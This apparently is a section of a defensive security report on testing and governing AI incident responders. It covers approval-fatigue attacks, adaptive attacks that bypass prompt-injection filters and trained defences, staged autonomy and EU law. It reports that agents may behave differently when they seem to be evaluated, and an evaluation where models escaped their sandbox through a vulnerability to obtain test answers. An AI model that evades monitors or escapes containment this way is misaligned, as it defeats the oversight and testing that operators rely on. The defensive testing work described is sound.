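In the same simulation, an attacker could hide one malicious action among harmless ones. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the chance rose above zero. These results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to data from real people. The weakness doesn't depend on the exact curve, because an attacker who can trigger alerts can also create approval requests.

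A defender can reduce this risk by limiting how many approval requests one source can generate and by combining requests about the same incident. The form of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that prompts often show a command without its effect on the user's files, and that frequent, uninformative prompts push people to allow everything. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. A plan gives people more to judge, though they may also disagree with plans more often.

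A request to approve an isolation should show the machine's name and owner, what will stop working, when the isolation will end, and the original sensor record instead of the agent's summary. *Habituation at the Gate* also suggests rotating reviewers and checking cases where one person has approved many requests in a row.

The system also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. If it acts anyway after ten minutes, an attacker can send a false trigger at 3 a.m., when nobody is likely to reject the request, but if it does nothing, a real intruder can strike at the same hour. A temporary measure is usually better. If an administrator's account looks suspicious, for example, the system could end the current session and demand a second proof of identity, then wait for approval to disable the account. The approval request must not go to the account under suspicion.

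### Safety interlocks in industrial plants

Disconnecting a machine is usually the cautious choice in an office, but it may be dangerous in a plant, because a pump or furnace keeps running after the responder isolates its controller. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) notes that malicious commands to valves, motors or robotic arms can cause damage at once, before anyone can filter or reverse them. A mistaken command from a defender's own software can cause the same kind of damage.

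Plants therefore use safety interlocks, physical or logical mechanisms that prevent a dangerous state whatever the main control system does. Suppose a pump fills a water tank and its controller normally stops it when the tank is 80% full. A separate float switch cuts the pump's power at 95%. If a forged alert makes the responder isolate the controller, the pump may keep running, but the switch stops it before the tank overflows. The switch must have its own connection to the pump. If it read the water level over the network, an attacker could falsify the reading, as in the water-plant experiments.

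An interlock prevents only the states its designer chose to rule out. If someone orders the plant to drain the tank to 20%, the float switch doesn't operate, even though the town may have lost its reserve for fighting fires. IETF's *OT Actuation Finality* (2026), a draft proposal and not a standard, describes the plant's safety system as the last physical backstop but warns that most harmful commands never trip it. The draft also says that an approved maintenance ticket must not by itself authorise a particular command. A command sent to the pump during scheduled maintenance can still be wrong.

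An action gate in a plant has to check the state of the process as well as the identity of the machine. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) proposes a design for physical devices such as door locks in which a separate guard program checks who sent the request, whether a time-limited permission covers it, and what the sensors currently report. Text in the request can't change the guard's decision. In the water plant, an operator could give the responder a 15-minute permission to isolate the pump's controller, provided a standby controller is running and the tank is between 40% and 80% full.

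Koutidis and colleagues argue that their fixed list of actions suits industrial plants because official guidance for plants already restricts automatic responses to actions that operators have vetted. They tested the list only on ordinary computers and web traffic, so its effect on a working plant is unknown. Operators could start cautiously by letting the system cut remote access from the office network, which leaves the controllers connected to the pumps and valves they run, and by requiring human approval for any action on the controllers. Even cutting remote access needs checking in advance, because some plants depend on remote operators at night.

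## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence with attacks that predate it, but an attacker who knows the defence can devise new ones. Even LogJack's fixed attack texts got past commercial filters almost every time, and an adaptive attacker can also revise any that fail.

A fixed test also measures how often a typical old attack works, but an attacker needs only one success. If each new wording of an attack has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k wordings succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An attacker who learns from failed attempts needs fewer attempts to reach the same odds.

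### Thirteen classifier defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 peer-reviewed defences for neural-network classifiers, all published at leading machine-learning conferences. They chose the defences to represent different ideas and reported on all of them. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and all 13 defences were claimed to withstand such an attacker.

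All 13 defences were weaker than their developers had claimed, and most were no better than an unprotected model. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the developers of the other one didn't reply.

Almost all of these developers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Such testing was rare in 2017, but by 2020 developers did it for nearly every new defence. But many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One defence, for example, deliberately made the model's gradients useless. That stops an attack that follows gradients, but an attacker who knows about the defence can use an attack that doesn't need them.

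Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the developers had tried. They concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing, because no single attack would have broken all 13 defences. They also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often left a model less robust than adversarial training alone, which is a reason to test the combination as well as its parts.

These results are evidence that competent researchers overrate their own defences. They can't be used as evasion rates for security products, because the attacks made small changes to a classifier's input and didn't have to produce working malware or valid traffic.

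### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 defences using programs that repeatedly revised an attack based on the defence's response, and a competition with more than 500 participants. Ten of the defences aim to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, aim to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model.

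| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore commands in data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |
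| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | Bypassed every time |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Several of these defences had looked almost perfect when tested with fixed attacks, which had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

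In the MELON test, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how MELON works and in 95% with full details. Keeping a design secret therefore helps a little, but most of the attack's success came from repeated attempts with feedback.

On a selected subset of cases, the human competitors together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defender who runs only automated attacks will therefore miss some that people can find. The result doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program, because the group succeeded if any one member did.

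Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Attackers targeting a filter could also see its confidence score. An outsider who plants text in a company's logs usually gets no such feedback unless they practise on their own copy of the product. The success rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

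None of the 12 defences limits the agent's permissions. The results are therefore a good reason to put an action gate behind the model, but they don't show how well a gate would withstand attackers who put in the same effort.

### A test plan for the whole responder

A test of a responder has to cover everything from the first log entry to the restored service. The defender should start by writing down what the attacker knows, what they can write to, what they can observe and how many attempts they get. For the payroll company, four kinds of tester would cover most of the range:

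| Tester | Can write to | Can observe | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Login page, emails, web requests | Dropped connections, locked accounts | Public documentation |
| Customer of the same product | The same | Every verdict on their own copy | Normal settings |
| Intruder on one laptop | That laptop's logs and traffic | Containment of that laptop | What the laptop reveals about the network |
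| Worst case | Any source the defender doesn't fully trust | All scores and decisions | The full design, including thresholds and prompts |

The worst case matters most for a defence that many companies use, since one leak, or one customer who patiently probes it, exposes every company using it. Nasr and colleagues likewise want human testers to have details of every defence in the system.

Testers should run each incident in four versions, with and without a real intrusion and, in each case, with and without manipulation. The versions without manipulation serve as a baseline. LogJack used harmless logs for this, but OpenSec had no baseline.

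The defender then needs at least four measurements:

- the share of real attacks that the system fails to contain, and how long it takes to contain the others
- the share of its actions that hit the wrong target
- the service lost, for example in users affected multiplied by hours
- the time from a wrong action until the service works again, including the time it takes someone to notice

Testers should measure the damage from wrong actions as well as count them. Suppose one responder wrongly isolates ten laptops for an hour each, and another wrongly isolates a payroll server with 200 users for three hours. Users lose 10 user-hours in the first case and 600 in the second, so the second responder does 60 times the damage with a tenth as many mistakes. Testers should also carry out each recovery instead of trusting the rollback plan.

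During each round, the testers see which component stopped them and change their approach. They should try both to hide attacks and to cause false triggers. They should also attack the safeguards by using up the action budget, waiting for an isolation to expire or flooding the reviewer with requests. Switching off one component at a time shows which ones the defence depends on. After the developers fix a weakness, the testers need new attacks for the next round, because the fix may stop only the old ones.

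A person should check the attacks scored as successful, as Nasr and colleagues did, because the models that researchers use to score attacks can also be fooled. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, also advises organisations to test how their defence continues when an AI tool fails or an attacker compromises it.

If the testers use AI agents as attackers, the test network needs strong isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI evaluation in which models with reduced safeguards left their test environment. The models reached the internet partly through a previously unknown software vulnerability, then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution to the test.

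### What a small test can establish

Suppose a system fails independently in each case with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent cases, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

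Provenance-bound gating had no failures in eight scenarios, but that count alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Agent-Lock had no failures in 15 adversarial cases, which is compatible with a rate of up to 18%.

Addington ran each of those 15 cases five times. Treating the 75 runs as independent would lower the bound to 3.9%, but if the gate handles a case correctly once, it will probably do so again. With m runs of each case and a correlation ρ between runs of the same case, the effective number of cases is roughly

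n × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 75 runs are equivalent to 25 independent cases, and the bound is about 11%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 15. We can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count cases and ignore the repeats. Different cases can also be related. For example, eight scenarios that use the same planted sentence with different server names are closer to one case than to eight.

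Even a large test bounds the failure rate only for attacks like the ones in it. Testing MetaSecAlign against thousands more fixed attacks would have measured its 2% failure rate more precisely, but an attacker who changed method would still have succeeded 96% of the time.

How a defence works can be stronger evidence than its score. Provenance-bound gating doesn't depend on how the planted text is worded, so testing it with more wordings would add little. Testers should instead look for mislabelled fields and for actions that bypass the gate.

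### Giving the system authority in stages

A system that passes these tests can next run in shadow mode, where it reads live alerts and records what it would have done but can't act. Analysts handle the same alerts without seeing its proposals, since they might otherwise copy its mistakes. Someone later checks each proposal against what the investigation found.

Slankamenac suggested that some processes could tolerate 1% or 2% of automatic actions being wrong. By the formula above, it takes 149 correct proposals in a row to show that the error rate is below 2%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At five proposed isolations a week, that is about 30 weeks for 2% and 60 weeks for 1%. If one proposal is wrong, it takes 236 proposals in total to show that the rate is below 2%.

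Few companies will wait that long, and they don't need to for a mild action. The company could first let the system block a single outside domain for a day, since a 10% error rate may be acceptable for that action, and keep collecting evidence on isolations. A good record on laptops shouldn't count towards letting the system act on servers.

Shadow mode can't show how an intruder would react to the system's actions, or whether the system can undo them. Letting the system act only with approval for a period tests its commands and recovery before it is allowed to act on its own.

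The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends this kind of gradual expansion. The agencies also want continuing evaluation to determine when to take autonomy away. For example, the company could decide in advance that after two wrong isolations in a week, the system will go back to acting only with human approval. An attacker could cause those two mistakes deliberately to slow the response, so the company needs enough analysts to manage without the automation.

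### Monitoring and retesting

A test result applies to one version of a system. A new model, a changed prompt, an extra tool or a reworded log message can reopen a weakness. The supplier of a hosted model may also update it without any action by the defender, so the contract with the supplier should let the defender keep the tested version until the new one has passed.

Saving every successful attack and repeating it after each update is sensible, but a short list can easily miss a rise in failures. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, a set of 20 independent cases will show no failures 36% of the time. With 59 cases, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%. Developers also tend to train models on old attacks, so each retest needs some new ones.

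Language-model agents are harder to test because they may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, according to joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies. Test incidents should therefore look like ordinary work, and the defender can place a few unannounced ones among live alerts. If a system does much better in announced tests than in unannounced ones, the defender should investigate.

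The same agencies advise operators to monitor an agent's tool calls and permission changes as well as its answers, to compare its reports with independent system logs, and to deny it write access to those logs. Defenders should also track how many alerts an automated responder closes, how many of its actions people reverse, and how often the gate refuses its requests. A sudden change in any of these may mean that the network or the model has changed, or that someone is probing the model. Until people know the cause, they can return the system to its last approved version with fewer permissions.

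### What official guidance and EU law require

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy whose guidance is voluntary, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) ask researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They also ask them to measure its accuracy and robustness together, since a defence often improves one and worsens the other. They warn that testing has limits, citing a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. They therefore suggest designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection can succeed.

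The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. A defender can use it to check which attacks a test plan has left out, but it isn't a standard that a product can pass. The five countries' agencies recommend it for this kind of planning, but caution that it concentrates on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

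On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance that advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice excludes an agent that can isolate a payroll server, and perhaps one that only reads security logs. The agencies that issued the guidance also admit that current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

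The Australian Signals Directorate's own advice on cyber defence, from later that month, is more permissive. It allows automatic actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible, but calls for a person to approve any high-impact or "state-changing" action. Isolating a laptop is reversible but also changes the state of the network, so it seems to fall under both rules. The most workable reading is that people approve this type of action in advance, with limits, and approve anything broader case by case.

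The EU AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, that includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Recital 76, part of the law's explanatory introduction, presents these as ways for outsiders to alter how a system behaves. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate.

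Article 15 doesn't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Under the EU AI Act, tools used only for cybersecurity generally don't count as high-risk in the critical-infrastructure category. That category covers safety components, and according to *Recital 55*, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't qualify as such. The European Commission excludes, for example, a system that monitors a power grid's communication networks for cyber threats, but includes one that detects anomalies in the grid's operation to support decisions about load or shutdown.

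A responder that can stop a pump or cut power may be harder to classify. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union tied the definition to whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A supplier that sells one product both to contain intruders and to keep a plant physically safe probably can't rely on the cybersecurity exception. Other high-risk categories can also apply, for instance if an employer uses a detector's profiles to evaluate staff.

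According to *Recital 77* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Its provider still has to meet the requirements for accuracy and robustness.

For most security tools, then, buyers have to ask for the evidence themselves. The Australian agency suggests asking vendors for measured results from real operations and an explanation of what happens when the AI fails. A buyer should also ask who tried to break the product, what access they had, how many separate cases they used, and how many attempts the best attack took.
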